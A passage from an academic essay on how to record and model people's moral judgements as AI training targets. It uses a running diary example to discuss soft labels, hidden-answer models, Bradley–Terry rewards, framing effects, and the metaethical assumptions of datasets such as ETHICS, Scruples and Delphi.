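Researchers also dispute how to interpret answers about other cultures. *Folk Moral Relativism* (Sarkissian, Park and colleagues, 2011) reports six studies in which people gave more relativist answers the less familiar the way of life of the person who disagreed, with examples including a warrior tribe and aliens who care only about making pentagons. Moss and colleagues find a later criticism convincing. In a 2021 study by Sousa and colleagues, participants seemed to assume that such distant people had not understood the act in question. If Maya thinks an alien does not know what a diary is, she can excuse its answer without becoming a relativist about Ana.

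*Moral progress, knowledge and error* (2024) gives some support to Pölzler and Wright. It reports that most people do not believe in objective moral progress, knowledge or error. They see these as less objective than progress, knowledge and error in science, and at most slightly more objective than in matters of convention or personal preference. Philosophers and philosophy students gave similar results, which makes misunderstanding a less likely explanation. The evidence from outside the United States is thinner. In *Moral objectivism in cross cultural perspective* (2015), James Beebe and colleagues reported that Chinese, Polish and Ecuadorian participants showed very similar patterns in how objective they considered ethical statements. In all three groups, the answers varied with how strongly people held their opinion, how much their society agreed, and their age. This suggests that the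 variation is not peculiar to Americans, but it does not show that Pölzler and Wright would find such high rates of anti-realism elsewhere.

### Does emotion show what a moral judgement is?

Some researchers have tried to learn what moral judgements are without relying on what people say about objectivity. The philosopher Jesse Prinz argues that a moral judgement consists partly of an emotion. In his view, when someone remembers hurting a friend and feels guilty, the guilt is their judgement that they did wrong. He first cites brain imaging that shows more activity in areas associated with emotion during moral decisions than during other decisions. But the same activity would appear if people reached moral judgements by reasoning and then felt upset about the conclusion, as someone might reason that smoking is dangerous and then feel anxious when lighting a cigarette.

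Prinz therefore relies more on experiments that change people's emotions. With Kendall Eskine and Natalie Kacinik, he gave people a bitter drink and found that they judged moral offences more severely. Other experimenters have used smells, film clips and hypnosis. Eskine also warned some people who had the bitter drink not to let the feeling influence them, and they judged less severely than a comparison group. Prinz also points to people with reduced emotions, such as psychopaths, who seem not to appreciate what is wrong with their actions.

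The experimental part of this case is weaker than it once looked. In 2015, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined 50 studies that induced disgust before or during a moral judgement. The average effect was small, and it disappeared when they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. In 2020, Eric Ghelfi and colleagues reported that they had repeated the bitter-drink experiment with 1,137 people, about 20 times as many as in the original, and found no reliable effect. In these studies, the cause of the emotion was unrelated to what was being judged, so Maya's anger at Ana may still contribute to her judgement. But the results remove much of the evidence that emotion causes moral judgement rather than merely accompanying it.

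Even if the experiments had succeeded, they would not have shown which metaethical theory is correct. A drink that makes people judge more harshly might change their beliefs as easily as their attitudes. And Prinz, who is not an expressivist, takes evidence that emotion is part of moral judgement to support a kind of relativism. He thinks that emotions represent things, as sadness represents a loss, and that moral judgements can therefore be true or false. He compares them to calling food "icky", which expresses a feeling and also attributes a property to the food.

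Prinz also tested what people commit themselves to when they use the word "immoral". He asked students to suppose scientists had discovered that the things people call immoral are of two different kinds. Three-quarters thought the word could stay as it was, because people react to both kinds in the same way. The same share said this about "red", while most thought similar discoveries about "beetle" or "tuberculosis" would make those words misleading. Prinz takes this as evidence that people who believe in moral objectivity hold it as an additional belief, which they could drop and still use the word "immoral". The survey is suggestive at best, since the majorities for "beetle" and "tuberculosis" were only 65% and 55%, and students may have been considering whether the words are useful rather than what they mean.

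### Can psychology settle whether moral judgements are beliefs?

In *Cognitivism, Non-Cognitivism, and Skepticism about Folk Psychology*, Harold (2012) doubts that philosophers can answer this question by analysing the concept of belief. Moral judgements resemble beliefs in some ways and desires in others, and Harold argues that the everyday concept of belief is not precise enough to settle such a hard case. The everyday concept of art might also not settle whether Marcel Duchamp's urinal is art.

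He supports this with studies of how people use other psychological concepts. In one, people considered George, who feels some guilt when he acts against a value he may hold. Most said that he really held the value if it was racial equality, but not if it was racial superiority. People are also poor judges of their own criteria. In an experiment, shoppers who were offered four identical pairs of stockings tended to choose the last pair, then explained their choice by a quality it did not have. A philosopher could define belief more precisely, but an opponent could define it differently, and the everyday concept would not show which of them was right.

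Harold admits that none of these studies tested the concept of belief itself. He also mentions, in a note, a way around his argument. William Lycan thinks "belief" may refer to a natural kind whose nature scientists could discover, as chemists discovered the nature of water. If so, psychologists might one day find out whether moral judgements belong to that kind. They have not done so yet, and Harold's argument gives a designer a further reason not to write "believes" into the description of Maya. Harold is more hopeful about research into narrower questions, such as whether the abilities people use in moral judgement respond to evidence.

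### Recording views about objectivity separately

Designers can record moral judgements before these disputes are settled. They can use the minimal description for all 70 people who condemned Ana, then ask each person about objectivity and store the reply separately. Maya's record might say that she holds Ana's act to be wrong and thinks a person from another culture who approves of it is mistaken. A realist and an expressivist can both accept that record. Noor's record might contain the same verdict, along with the view that Noor and the person who approves are both right.

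The question should come after the verdict, so that it cannot influence it, and the team should ask it separately about each case, since most people's views vary between issues. Short questions about different things are safer than a single score for objectivism:

- If someone from your own culture says that Ana did nothing wrong, is one of you mistaken?
- What if that person comes from a culture where nearly everyone approves of reading diaries?
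- Would it still have been wrong if you and everyone you know had approved of it?
- Does this apply to people everywhere?
- How many people in your country do you think would agree with you?

Respondents also need an option to say they have no view. The team should keep the exact wording and the unscored answers, because later users may classify the answers differently. Even so, the team won't be able to tell from any of these questions whether Maya is a realist or a quasi-realist.

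A person can be certain that an act was wrong without thinking that everyone who disagrees has made a mistake, so Noor's reply is not evidence that she is less sure about Ana. Goodwin and Darley's students similarly agreed strongly with several statements of taste, including ones about singers and writers, but still called them opinions.

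## How would a minimal specification be written as a training target?

A specification for moral data needs a record of each person's answers and a target that the system learns to predict from those records. Most choices that could favour a metaethical theory are made when defining the target, but a designer can leave them open only if the record is detailed enough to support more than one target.

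### The record, field by field

Maya's record might look like this:

| Field | Maya's entry |
|---|---|
| Case text | "Ana secretly read her brother's diary." |
| Question wording | "Was what Ana did morally wrong?" |
| Answer options | Yes; no |
| Who answered | Respondent 417, aged 34, keeps a diary |
| When | 12 May, and again on 19 May |
| Conditions | Online, alone, no time limit; third of six cases, after one about a stolen bicycle |
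| Verdict | Yes, both times |

The case text has to be exactly what Maya read. It leaves out the brother's age and Ana's reason for opening the diary. One reader may imagine that Ana was worried about her brother's safety, and another that she was nosy. They would be judging different acts, so their disagreement may not be a moral one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a similar problem in *Diverging Preferences*, which examined why people disagree when they choose between two chatbot responses. In samples from two datasets, 20% and 22% of the disagreements involved a request that people could reasonably interpret in more than one way.

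The question wording matters because some people distinguish "wrong" from "unacceptable", and because some words push people towards an answer. *Moral judgment reloaded*, a set of moral dilemmas for experiments, leaves "kill" and "save" out of its final questions for the second reason. In a case about an overloaded aircraft, the question refers to throwing someone out and keeping the others in the air.

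The answer options can change the result even when nobody changes their mind. Suppose 18 of the 100 respondents were undecided, and 10 of them said yes and 8 said no because they had to choose. With a "not sure" option, the team would have recorded 60 yes, 22 no and 18 unsure. The share saying yes would fall from 70% to 60%, or rise to 73% if the team counted only people with a definite view.

An anonymous number for each respondent lets later users link Maya's answers, which they need to do to tell how stable her judgements are. Details such as age let them compare groups. The date matters because opinions change, and the conditions include anything else about the session that might affect an answer. The verdict should be whatever Maya chose, with no corrections.

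The team may still exclude people, but not because of which side they took. It can drop a respondent who failed a comprehension check, for example. But if it drops people because they often disagree with the majority, which can look like ordinary quality control, it removes the disagreement it set out to record. A team can also lose disagreement by dropping whole cases. Zhang and colleagues note that the public version of one of their datasets, HelpSteer2, had left out examples on which people disagreed strongly, and they put those examples back.

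Researchers already use a format close to this one. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which teams train systems on four datasets that preserve disagreement. Each item includes its text, each person's answer and ID number, a single "hard" label, and a soft label giving the share of people who chose each answer. A separate file holds details about the people, such as age and gender. The datasets cover sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and whether one sentence follows from another, not morality. The fields common to all four also leave out the date and the order in which people saw the items, both of which a moral dataset would need.

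### The target as a conditional probability

From such records, a designer can define the target as

P(verdict | case, question, group, time, conditions).

This is the probability that a person drawn at random from the group would give the verdict if asked the question about the case at that time and under those conditions. "Question" covers both the wording and the answer options. If the 100 respondents are a random sample of the group, the best estimate for "wrong" in the diary case is 0.70, give or take about 9 percentage points.

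The figure of 0.70 is a prediction of what people will answer, so supporters of all five metaethical theories can accept it. It is not the probability that Ana did wrong or a measure of how wrong her act was, and it does not imply that anybody was 70% sure.

Every item after the bar can change the answers. If the designer leaves one out, the target becomes an average over whatever values that item happened to have in the data. Some averaging is unavoidable because designers can't record every condition, but they should find out which conditions matter before leaving any out. Experiments on moral judgement show that two easily overlooked conditions matter a good deal.

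### Framing and order effects

A framing effect is a change in people's answers caused by describing the same situation in different words. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested for such effects in 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. In one scenario, a disease threatens 800 people. Some participants read that one programme would save 200 of them, and that the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Other participants read about the same programmes in terms of how many people would die.

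Among the philosophers, 79% chose the risky programme when the descriptions mentioned dying and 32% when they mentioned being saved. (These figures combine the disease scenario with a similar one about a nuclear accident.) The figures for the other participants were 83% and 43%. A dataset that mixed the two wordings equally without recording which was which would put the philosophers at about 56%, which is wrong by more than 20 points for either wording.

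An order effect is a change in people's answers caused by what they judged before. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked about a runaway boxcar that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as neutral, people who saw this case first rated diverting the boxcar 3.2 on average, which is on the good side. People who had just judged a case in which someone pushes or drops a person into the boxcar's path rated it 4.2 on average, slightly on the bad side. Asking participants to reflect, making them wait 15 seconds and encouraging them to consider other ways of describing the case did not reduce either effect, so a designer probably can't remove them with better instructions.

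A designer also can't apply a standard correction for order. In *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*, Troop and Lagnado (2025) gave 1,023 people pairs of life-or-death legal cases across five studies. In each pair, order changed the answers to one case but had little effect on the answers to the other. Sometimes the second answer moved towards the first and sometimes away from it. So the record has to include which case came before Ana's, not just that hers was third. The order of information within a case may matter as well. *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation* tested whether answers depend on learning what someone intended before or after learning what happened, and on answering a question about wrongness before or after one about punishment.

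Calling these effects biases, as people usually do, assumes that the wording or the order ought not to matter. Schwitzgebel and Cushman discuss David Mandel's suggestion that people may understand "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". If so, the two descriptions don't mean the same thing, and it may be rational to answer differently. They reply that the pattern should then have been just as strong in the second scenario people saw, but the answers there moved closer to an even split. A designer can avoid deciding who is right by recording the wording as a condition. Averaging over wordings assumes that the difference is irrelevant, and keeping only the "unbiased" wording assumes that it is better.

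Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that earlier studies of moral framing gave different wordings to different people. Such a study can show that the distribution of answers shifts, which is enough for the target above. But before describing Maya as holding a stable view, a designer needs to know how many individuals would change their own answer, and finding that out requires asking the same person with both wordings.

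### Majority labels and soft labels

The 70–30 split can produce at least four training targets, and they treat the 30 very differently.

The simplest training target is a majority label. If most people judge an act wrong, the designer records "wrong" and discards the other judgements, so a split of 51 to 49 produces the same label as a unanimous verdict. Training then rewards certainty, however much people disagreed. Under cross-entropy, a common way of scoring predictions, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded answer. A model that gives "wrong" a probability of 0.99 gets a penalty of 0.010 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), while one that gives it 0.70 gets 0.357.

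With a soft label, the recorded answer is 0.70 for "wrong" and 0.30 for "not wrong". If the model predicts p for "wrong", its cost is

−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p).

Predicting 0.70 gives a loss of 0.611 nats, and predicting 0.99 gives 1.389. The loss is lowest at exactly 0.70, so the model does best by reproducing the split, and the designer treats the disagreement as variation among people. Training on the 100 separate verdicts has the same result, because the same formula gives their average loss. The designer therefore does not have to discard the individual records to obtain a soft label.

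Cross-entropy is an awkward measure for comparing cases, however, because even a perfect prediction has a loss above zero when people are divided. A model that predicts Ana's case exactly has a loss of 0.611, while a model that predicts 0.60 for an act that everyone condemned has a better loss, 0.511, despite being 40 percentage points off. Leonardelli and colleagues stopped using cross-entropy to score their competition after a 2024 paper by Rizzi, a member of their group, and others showed that it had counterintuitive properties. For simple categories, they now add up the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares, which gives 0 for predicting 0.70 in Ana's case and 0.58 for predicting 0.99.

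The best recent evidence that soft labels teach a model more than majority labels do comes from outside ethics. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, used 3,113 pairs of sentences, with 100 people judging whether one sentence followed from, contradicted or was neutral towards the other. Training on soft labels instead of majority labels hardly changed how often a model picked the most popular answer (78% of the time, against 77%), but it raised the correlation between the model's uncertainty and people's disagreement from 0.49 to 0.64. Kohli also tried label smoothing, which needs only the majority answer and moves a fixed amount of probability from it to the other answers in every case. This never raised the correlation above 0.49, since a model can't learn which cases are contested from labels that have the same uncertainty in every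 case.

Kohli's results also show that a test can favour majority labels without anyone intending it. The model trained on majority labels had a lower error on a standard measure of calibration, 0.04 against 0.10. That measure counts the majority answer as the truth, so a model that correctly predicts a 62% share looks underconfident. A team could adopt soft labels for Ana's case and then reject the resulting model because it scored worse on such a measure.

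### One hidden answer

A third target comes from medicine. Doctors' records about a patient contain errors, and often nobody can check them against the truth. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rate without knowing the true answers. Their model assumes that each case has one true answer, which nobody sees, and that each observer reports it with a certain pattern of errors. The algorithm starts with provisional answers, such as the majority's, and estimates each observer's errors by comparing their reports with those answers. It then re-estimates the answers, giving more weight to observers who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the results barely change.

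For the diary, suppose that the 100 respondents are independent, that each gives the hidden answer 70% of the time, and that the two possible answers are equally likely at the start. If the hidden answer is "wrong", the probability of the verdicts the team recorded is 0.7⁷⁰ × 0.3³⁰. If it is "not wrong", the probability is 0.3⁷⁰ × 0.7³⁰. Dividing the first by the second gives

(0.7/0.3)⁴⁰ ≈ 5 × 10¹⁴,

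or about 500 trillion to 1 in favour of "wrong". Even a split of 55 to 45 would give odds of nearly 5,000 to 1. On this model the 30 have simply made errors, and there are so many respondents that their errors hardly affect the conclusion.

Real data can produce much the same result. Kohli applied the Dawid–Skene model to two datasets in which many people had rated content as safe or unsafe. The model assigned more than 99% probability to its answer for 92% of the items in one dataset and 98% in the other. It estimated that people rated the items it classed as safe correctly only 50% to 61% of the time, so it treated many of the dissenting answers as errors. Kohli notes that the test shows only that the model's answers differ from the recorded shares of safe and unsafe ratings, which someone who thinks there is a hidden truth will not regard as the right standard.

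### Reward gaps

Most chatbot developers collect comparisons instead of verdicts. Suppose that the team shows 100 people two replies to Ana, one telling her that reading the diary was wrong and the other telling her it was fine, and 70 prefer the first. Developers usually turn such choices into rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each reply a score r and assumes that

P(a person prefers reply A to reply B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

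Setting this probability to 0.70 gives a gap in value between the two replies of ln(7/3), or about 0.85. A split of 99 to 1 would give 4.60 and an even split would give 0, so the model treats the replies as closer in value the more evenly people divide.

That is reasonable if the 100 people are all unsure between two similar replies, but misleading if 70 strongly prefer one and 30 strongly prefer the other. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) sets out the assumptions behind the usual interpretation, including that every response has a fixed utility value and that differences among annotators follow a particular bell-shaped distribution. A single percentage does not show whether a moral disagreement fits these assumptions. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices alone are not enough to determine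 how preferences are distributed among people who differ, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more responses.

Comparisons also don't show, as verdicts do, whether people condemn what Ana did, so the team has to ask them that directly. Adding the same number to both scores doesn't change the model's predictions, so a gap of 0.85 shows only which reply people tend to prefer. Someone might prefer the first reply while thinking that both are bad, and someone who thinks Ana did nothing wrong might still choose it because it is better written.

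Reward models often don't reproduce even the split. Zhang and colleagues found that people's preferences diverged in 39% of the comparisons in one dataset and 24% in the other, and that most of these disagreements came from individual preferences rather than mistakes. Standard reward models favoured one response about as strongly when people disagreed as when they agreed, even when trained on every individual choice rather than only the majority's. Models that predicted a range of rewards for each response were better at identifying the divisive cases.

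Developers can also lose the spread of people's judgements by assigning scores directly. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) gave each of 50 actions a single morality score, which served as a learning agent's average reward for that action, and counted actions scoring below 50 as bad. They added random variation of the same size to every reward, so the agent could not use that variation to learn which actions people disagreed about. They wanted to simulate learning one person's values, and a single score is easier to defend for one person than for 100.

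| Target | Result for the diary | What the disagreement becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | "Wrong" | Nothing |
| Soft label | 0.70 | Variation among people |
| One hidden answer | About 5 × 10¹⁴ to 1 for "wrong" | Error by the 30 |
| Bradley–Terry reward | A gap of about 0.85 | Closeness in value |

The arithmetic is compatible with both of these interpretations. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes GLAD, an extension of the Dawid–Skene model in which the probability of a correct answer depends on the annotator's ability multiplied by the item's easiness. The formula has the same form as Bradley–Terry's. If people answer correctly 70% of the time, ability times easiness is also ln(7/3), or about 0.85. In Bradley–Terry, that number means that two replies are close in value, while in GLAD it means that the question is fairly hard.

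### Does a hidden answer assume realism?

The choice between the hidden-answer model and the soft label corresponds poorly to the divide between realists and expressivists. The hidden-answer model assumes that each case has one correct answer, which constructivists also believe. A quasi-realist who condemns Ana can accept that assumption too, and can add that most people are fairly good at judging such matters.

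But the model is not neutral either. A relativist who thinks the 70 people and the 30 people have different standards will want a separate answer for each standard. A traditional expressivist will deny that there is a hidden answer. An error theorist will say that no act is wrong, so all 70 people who judged this one wrong are mistaken.

A realist may also reject the model, because it assumes not only that there is an answer but also that people are more likely to be right than wrong and that they err independently. If each person were right only 30% of the time, the same verdicts would give the same enormous odds for "not wrong", and we couldn't tell from the verdicts which assumption is true. Independence matters too. If the 100 respondents came from ten groups of ten friends, the friends in each group always agreed, and seven groups said yes and three said no, there would be only ten independent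 opinions. The odds would then fall to (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1. People who grew up with the same moral teaching may be more like these friends than like independent witnesses.

Which answer Maya meant to give is one question in this dataset that does have a single answer on every metaethical theory. She may have clicked the wrong button or misread "wrong" as "strong", so a designer can safely treat her repeated answers as imperfect signs of the verdict she intended. One of the datasets that Leonardelli and colleagues used suggests how to find such slips. Its creators had four people label each item and explain their labels, then asked them to judge whether each label and explanation made sense together. A label that the annotator no longer defends is probably an error, whereas one that the annotator can explain is more likely to be a real difference of opinion.

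### What a pooled figure hides

So far the 100 respondents have formed one group. Suppose that 50 of them keep diaries, and that 45 of the diary keepers and 25 of the other 50 said that Ana did wrong.

| | Diary keepers | Others | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "wrong" | 45 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 70 of 100 |
| Majority label | "Wrong" | Tie | "Wrong" |
| Soft label | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Odds of a hidden "wrong" | 5 × 10¹⁴ to 1 | 1 to 1 | 5 × 10¹⁴ to 1 |
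| Bradley–Terry gap, for the same split | 2.20 | 0 | 0.85 |

The pooled share of 0.70 matches neither group's share. If the hidden-answer model again assumes that everyone is right 70% of the time, all its confidence comes from the diary keepers, because the other group's answers cancel out. A model that predicts a separate share for each group has an average log loss of 0.509 nats instead of 0.611, so adding the group to the target also improves the predictions.

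Even the pooled soft label depends on whom the team recruited. If diary keepers make up a fifth of the population, the share that would condemn Ana is about 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.50, or 0.58. The designer has to say which population the target describes, and that is a political choice.

It is also unclear which groups to use. Dividing the same 100 people by age might show no difference, while dividing them by four two-valued characteristics at once would leave about six people in each group. One team in the competition that Leonardelli and colleagues describe found that nationality and ethnicity improved its predictions most, but warned about relying on such features. A group label is a poor guide to an individual; for example, five of the diary keepers saw nothing wrong in what Ana did.

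A designer can avoid fixing the groups in advance by predicting each person's verdicts. For the same competition, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, gave language models examples of one person's earlier labels and had them predict that person's next label. Combining these predictions produced soft labels that were competitive with other methods. This is a good reason to keep individual answers, since a designer can calculate group shares from them but can't recover them from group shares. However, the team should never store a prediction of Maya's verdict as a verdict she gave.

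### How many people should answer?

Kohli notes that most datasets in language research have only three to five answers per item, which is too few for a divided moral case. If 70% of a population would condemn Ana, a majority of three people chosen at random would still answer "not wrong" about 22% of the time. A soft label based on three answers could only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1.

The number of people needed per item depends on the purpose. Kohli trained models on smaller samples of the 100 answers and found that about ten people per item were enough for most of the improvement in predicting the shares. Learning which items were more contested than others took between 20 and 50. Kohli expects these numbers to vary with the task, and moral questions with more possible answers or more relevant groups may well need more people. A team that wants reliable separate shares for diary keepers and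 others needs enough people in each group.

### A checklist for minimality

Dworkin's argument implies that designers take a side if they justify recording disagreement by saying that nobody is really right. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) gives a similar reason, arguing that subjective labelling tasks have no "single true label" to uncover, so researchers should capture and use disagreement. A designer can follow this advice in Ana's case without giving that reason.

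Other commitments are easier to spot because researchers state them. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) say they take a consequentialist view of values, and they represent a person's value system as a weighted sum of rewards. In a weighted sum, enough of one value can generally make up for the loss of another. Someone who thinks certain acts are wrong whatever their benefits will not accept this. These modelling choices are reasonable for the paper's simulated firefighters and drivers, but a minimal specification would leave them out.

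A specification is minimal if a designer can answer yes to all of these questions:

1. Could a realist, an expressivist, a relativist, a constructivist and an error theorist each accept every field as accurate, including its name? "Ground truth" and "annotator error" would fail if they referred to Ana's act and not to which button Maya meant to press.
2. Could another team show new respondents exactly the same text, question and options, in the same order?
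3. Does it keep each person's verdict, so that someone who disagrees with the designer's target can calculate a different one?
4. Does it keep "not sure" and missing answers separate from "not wrong"?
5. Does it say which group the target describes and how the team recruited its members?
6. Did the team set its rules for excluding people and cases without looking at which side anyone took?
7. Do the training method and the test both work without assuming that each case has one correct answer?
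8. Does it avoid combining verdicts into a score that only some ethical theories would accept?
9. Does it stop at predicting what people would answer, without saying what a system should do about it?

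## What do existing datasets and model specifications assume?

A team that plans to ask about Ana can decide in advance to keep every answer. But most developers work with data someone else collected, often for another purpose, and have to infer what the labels mean from the collectors' description. In it, the collectors often make a modest claim about what people judged and a bolder one about what a model learns from those judgements.

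### The cases that ETHICS leaves out

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 examples for testing whether language models can predict widely shared moral judgements. Its five parts are named after ideas in moral philosophy, and people answered a different question for each.

| Part | What people judged | What the team kept |
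|---|---|---|
| Justice | Whether an ordinary person could reasonably give a certain excuse for unequal treatment, or claim to deserve something | Items on which at least 4 of 5 workers agreed |
| Deontology | Whether an excuse for refusing a request, or a duty attached to a role, is reasonable | Items on which at least 4 of 5 workers agreed |
| Virtue ethics | Whether a character in a scenario shows a certain trait | Traits on which all 3 workers agreed |
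| Utilitarianism | Which scenarios are more pleasant for the person in them | Sets whose ranking a majority of 7 workers confirmed |
| Commonsense, short | Whether the narrator did something clearly wrong | Items on which at least 4 of 5 workers agreed |
| Commonsense, long | Whether the narrator was in the wrong | Forum posts with at least 100 votes, 95% of them for the same answer |

Only the commonsense part is directly about whether somebody did wrong. In the utilitarianism part, workers ranked scenarios as a typical person from the US would, which they could do without accepting that pleasure is all that matters. These labels are estimates of how other people would react, and a designer who treated them as the workers' own moral verdicts would misdescribe them.

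The filtering matters most for a divided case like Ana's. Suppose that 70% of the workers who might see it would call it wrong. If five of them label it, at least four will say "wrong" about 53% of the time, and at least four will say "not wrong" about 3% of the time. The other 44% of the time, the team drops the case. If the case gets in as "wrong", it has the same label as kicking a dog.

The long examples come from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues also built a separate set of about 1,000 contested posts, but included only those with a vote split between 40–60 and 60–40. Ana's case would fail both this test and the 95% rule. Any post on which the larger side has between 60% and 95% of the votes appears in neither set.

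Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to test whether models grasp uncontroversial judgements, so they avoided topics such as capital punishment. They warn against using ETHICS for dilemmas or for matters on which people disagree significantly, and they say the dataset is large enough to measure a model's ethical knowledge but not to teach it. ETHICS is defensible as a test of easy cases, but as a training target it would teach a model that people hardly ever disagree. Nobody can correct this from the original answers, because the team did not save the uncleaned data.

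The trained models were poor at telling contested posts from clear ones. When the researchers used each model's uncertainty to separate the two, the best of three models scored 69% on a measure where guessing scores 50%, and the others scored 58% and 56%. These are small models from 2020, but the training labels contained little information about which cases called for less certainty.

Hendrycks and colleagues also describe the labels in two ways. They say that models "predict widespread moral judgments", which supporters of every metaethical theory could accept. But they say that the commonsense part of their dataset tests knowledge of what *should be*, whereas earlier datasets test knowledge of what is the case. An error theorist thinks there is no knowledge of what should be, and anyone who disagrees with a label will deny that it records such knowledge.

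What a small follow-up study shows about the labels depends on what a reader takes them to describe. The original workers were English speakers from the US, Canada and Britain. When ten workers from India relabelled each of the short test examples, their majority answer matched the existing label 93.9% of the time. Hendrycks and colleagues say this suggests "some disagreement about the ground truth" across cultures, although they suspect that many of the mismatches came from unfamiliar idioms. If the label records what the original workers judged, the Indian answers are data about another group and cannot show that the label is wrong.

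### Scruples and Delphi

Nicholas Lourie and colleagues used the same kind of forum post for Scruples, a dataset of about 625,000 judgements on 32,000 real anecdotes. They kept the spread of judgements for each anecdote (a 70–30 split, for example), which amounts to a soft label. One of their main conclusions was that many situations divide people. The judgements come from people who chose to post on one forum and could read each other's answers, so they are a poor guide to the views of any wider population.

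Even a dataset that preserves disagreement can be presented with a strong claim about what models learn from it. *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (LaCroix and Luccioni, 2025) quotes Lourie and colleagues as saying that a dataset of dilemmas "enables models to learn basic ethical understanding". A model that predicts the votes well has learned how readers of the forum vote. Whether that is ethical understanding depends on what else one thinks understanding requires, and on whether those readers are good at ethics.

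Delphi, which Liwei Jiang and colleagues released in 2021, answered moral questions from the public. The team trained it on about 1.7 million judgements from several existing datasets, including parts of ETHICS and Scruples, so the people who supplied the labels had answered different questions. Delphi combined these judgements into short verdicts such as "it's wrong". Its developers presented it as a model of what people judge. Zeerak Talat and colleagues objected that its answers were still normative, because calling an act right or wrong does more than describe opinion.

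The objection seems right about how the answers are phrased. Someone who asks whether they may read their sister's diary and gets the reply "it's wrong" has received moral advice, whatever the developers intended. The reply "most people in our data would call it wrong" would have been a report of people's judgements. The same training data could support either reply, so a system trained on a neutral dataset may still give moral advice.

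### Newer datasets

Researchers have since built many more moral datasets, and in many cases they still look for consensus. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) searched the available datasets for questions with two reasonable answers, each expressing a recognisable point of view. They rejected most datasets of moral judgements because these test whether models match a population's consensus about whether an act is right. The rejected datasets include ETHICS, Delphi and Scruples, though this is a little unfair to Scruples because it kept its disagreements.

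The datasets without a single correct answer had other shortcomings for their purpose. Some label the situation but not the answers, some offer no alternative answers, and some attach several points of view to one answer. A designer who only wants to predict verdicts doesn't need labels on the answers, but few datasets help explain why people disagree about Ana.

One recent dataset comes closer to a minimal target. *The pluralistic moral gap* (Giuseppe Russo and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with people on 1,618 real-life dilemmas. For each dilemma, the dataset records the distribution of people's yes-or-no judgements and the reasons they gave in their own words. The models reproduced human judgements only where people largely agreed, and did much worse as disagreement grew. They also appealed to a narrower range of values than people did. So a high score on cases like those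 in ETHICS is weak evidence that a model would predict 70% for Ana.

### Can a benchmark measure how ethical a system is?

LaCroix and Luccioni argue that no benchmark could measure ethics. They define a benchmark as a dataset combined with a metric, and a model does well if its outputs match the answers in the dataset. A benchmark for ethics would need answers that are morally correct, but researchers only have a record of opinion.

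LaCroix and Luccioni's main example is the Moral Machine, an online game in which people chose between outcomes of unavoidable car accidents, such as sparing the young or the elderly. Even if a car's software always agreed with the average player, that would not settle whether the average player was right. Anyone who concludes from the players' choices that cars ought to act the same way has derived an "ought" from an "is". LaCroix and Luccioni note that the game's creators were careful to call their data descriptive, and that several of them later used it to propose a voting-based system for making ethical decisions.

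LaCroix and Luccioni argue that saying a benchmark measures ethics assumes that there are moral facts and that researchers have access to them. They call this assumption moral realism and point out that it is highly contested. If non-cognitivists are right, a benchmark could at most measure agreement with people's attitudes, and if error theorists are right, there are no moral facts for the answers to match.

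This step is not justified, because constructivists and quasi-realists can also call some labels correct, just as they can accept the hidden-answer model. To call the labels correct, a researcher needs to defend the verdicts themselves, which is a task in ethics. LaCroix and Luccioni make a stronger point when they complain that researchers usually offer no defence.

They also consider an analogy with unicorns. A vision system can learn to tell unicorns from zebras although unicorns do not exist, so perhaps a model could learn moral labels even if there are no moral facts. They reply that unicorn labels are accurate because they describe real pictures and because people agree on what counts as a unicorn. Researchers could likewise label social conventions or preferences accurately, but they would then be measuring those, not ethics.

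For a designer with a minimal target, that reply is a concession. Like the pictures, verdicts exist whether or not there are moral facts, and researchers can score a model's predictions against them.

The remaining argument is meant to work even if realism is true. The world contains more kinds of situation than any dataset can cover, and rare situations can be the most dangerous. LaCroix and Luccioni call this the long tail problem and conclude that it, too, makes an ethics benchmark impossible. It does show that no finite test can guarantee good behaviour in every case, but tests for driving or medicine have the same limit and still measure something. The problem also affects predictions of verdicts, since a model that predicts people's answers about diaries may fail badly on a case unlike any in its data. The team could at least detect that failure by asking people about the new case,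 if those people have a settled view of it.

LaCroix and Luccioni recommend that researchers talk about values instead of ethics, because values are "unambiguously relative" and the word prompts people to ask whose values they are. That is a good question, but the claim that values are relative is not metaethically neutral, since many realists think some things are valuable regardless of who values them. A designer can stay neutral by writing "what these 100 people value", which is relative only in that it describes particular people.

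The argument is therefore not an objection to a target meant only to predict verdicts, but it limits what anyone may claim about a good score. LaCroix and Luccioni imagine a company that trains a car on the players' choices, scores well, and advertises the car as more ethical than a competitor's. A careful specification would not stop the company from advertising the car this way, but it would make the claim easy to refute.

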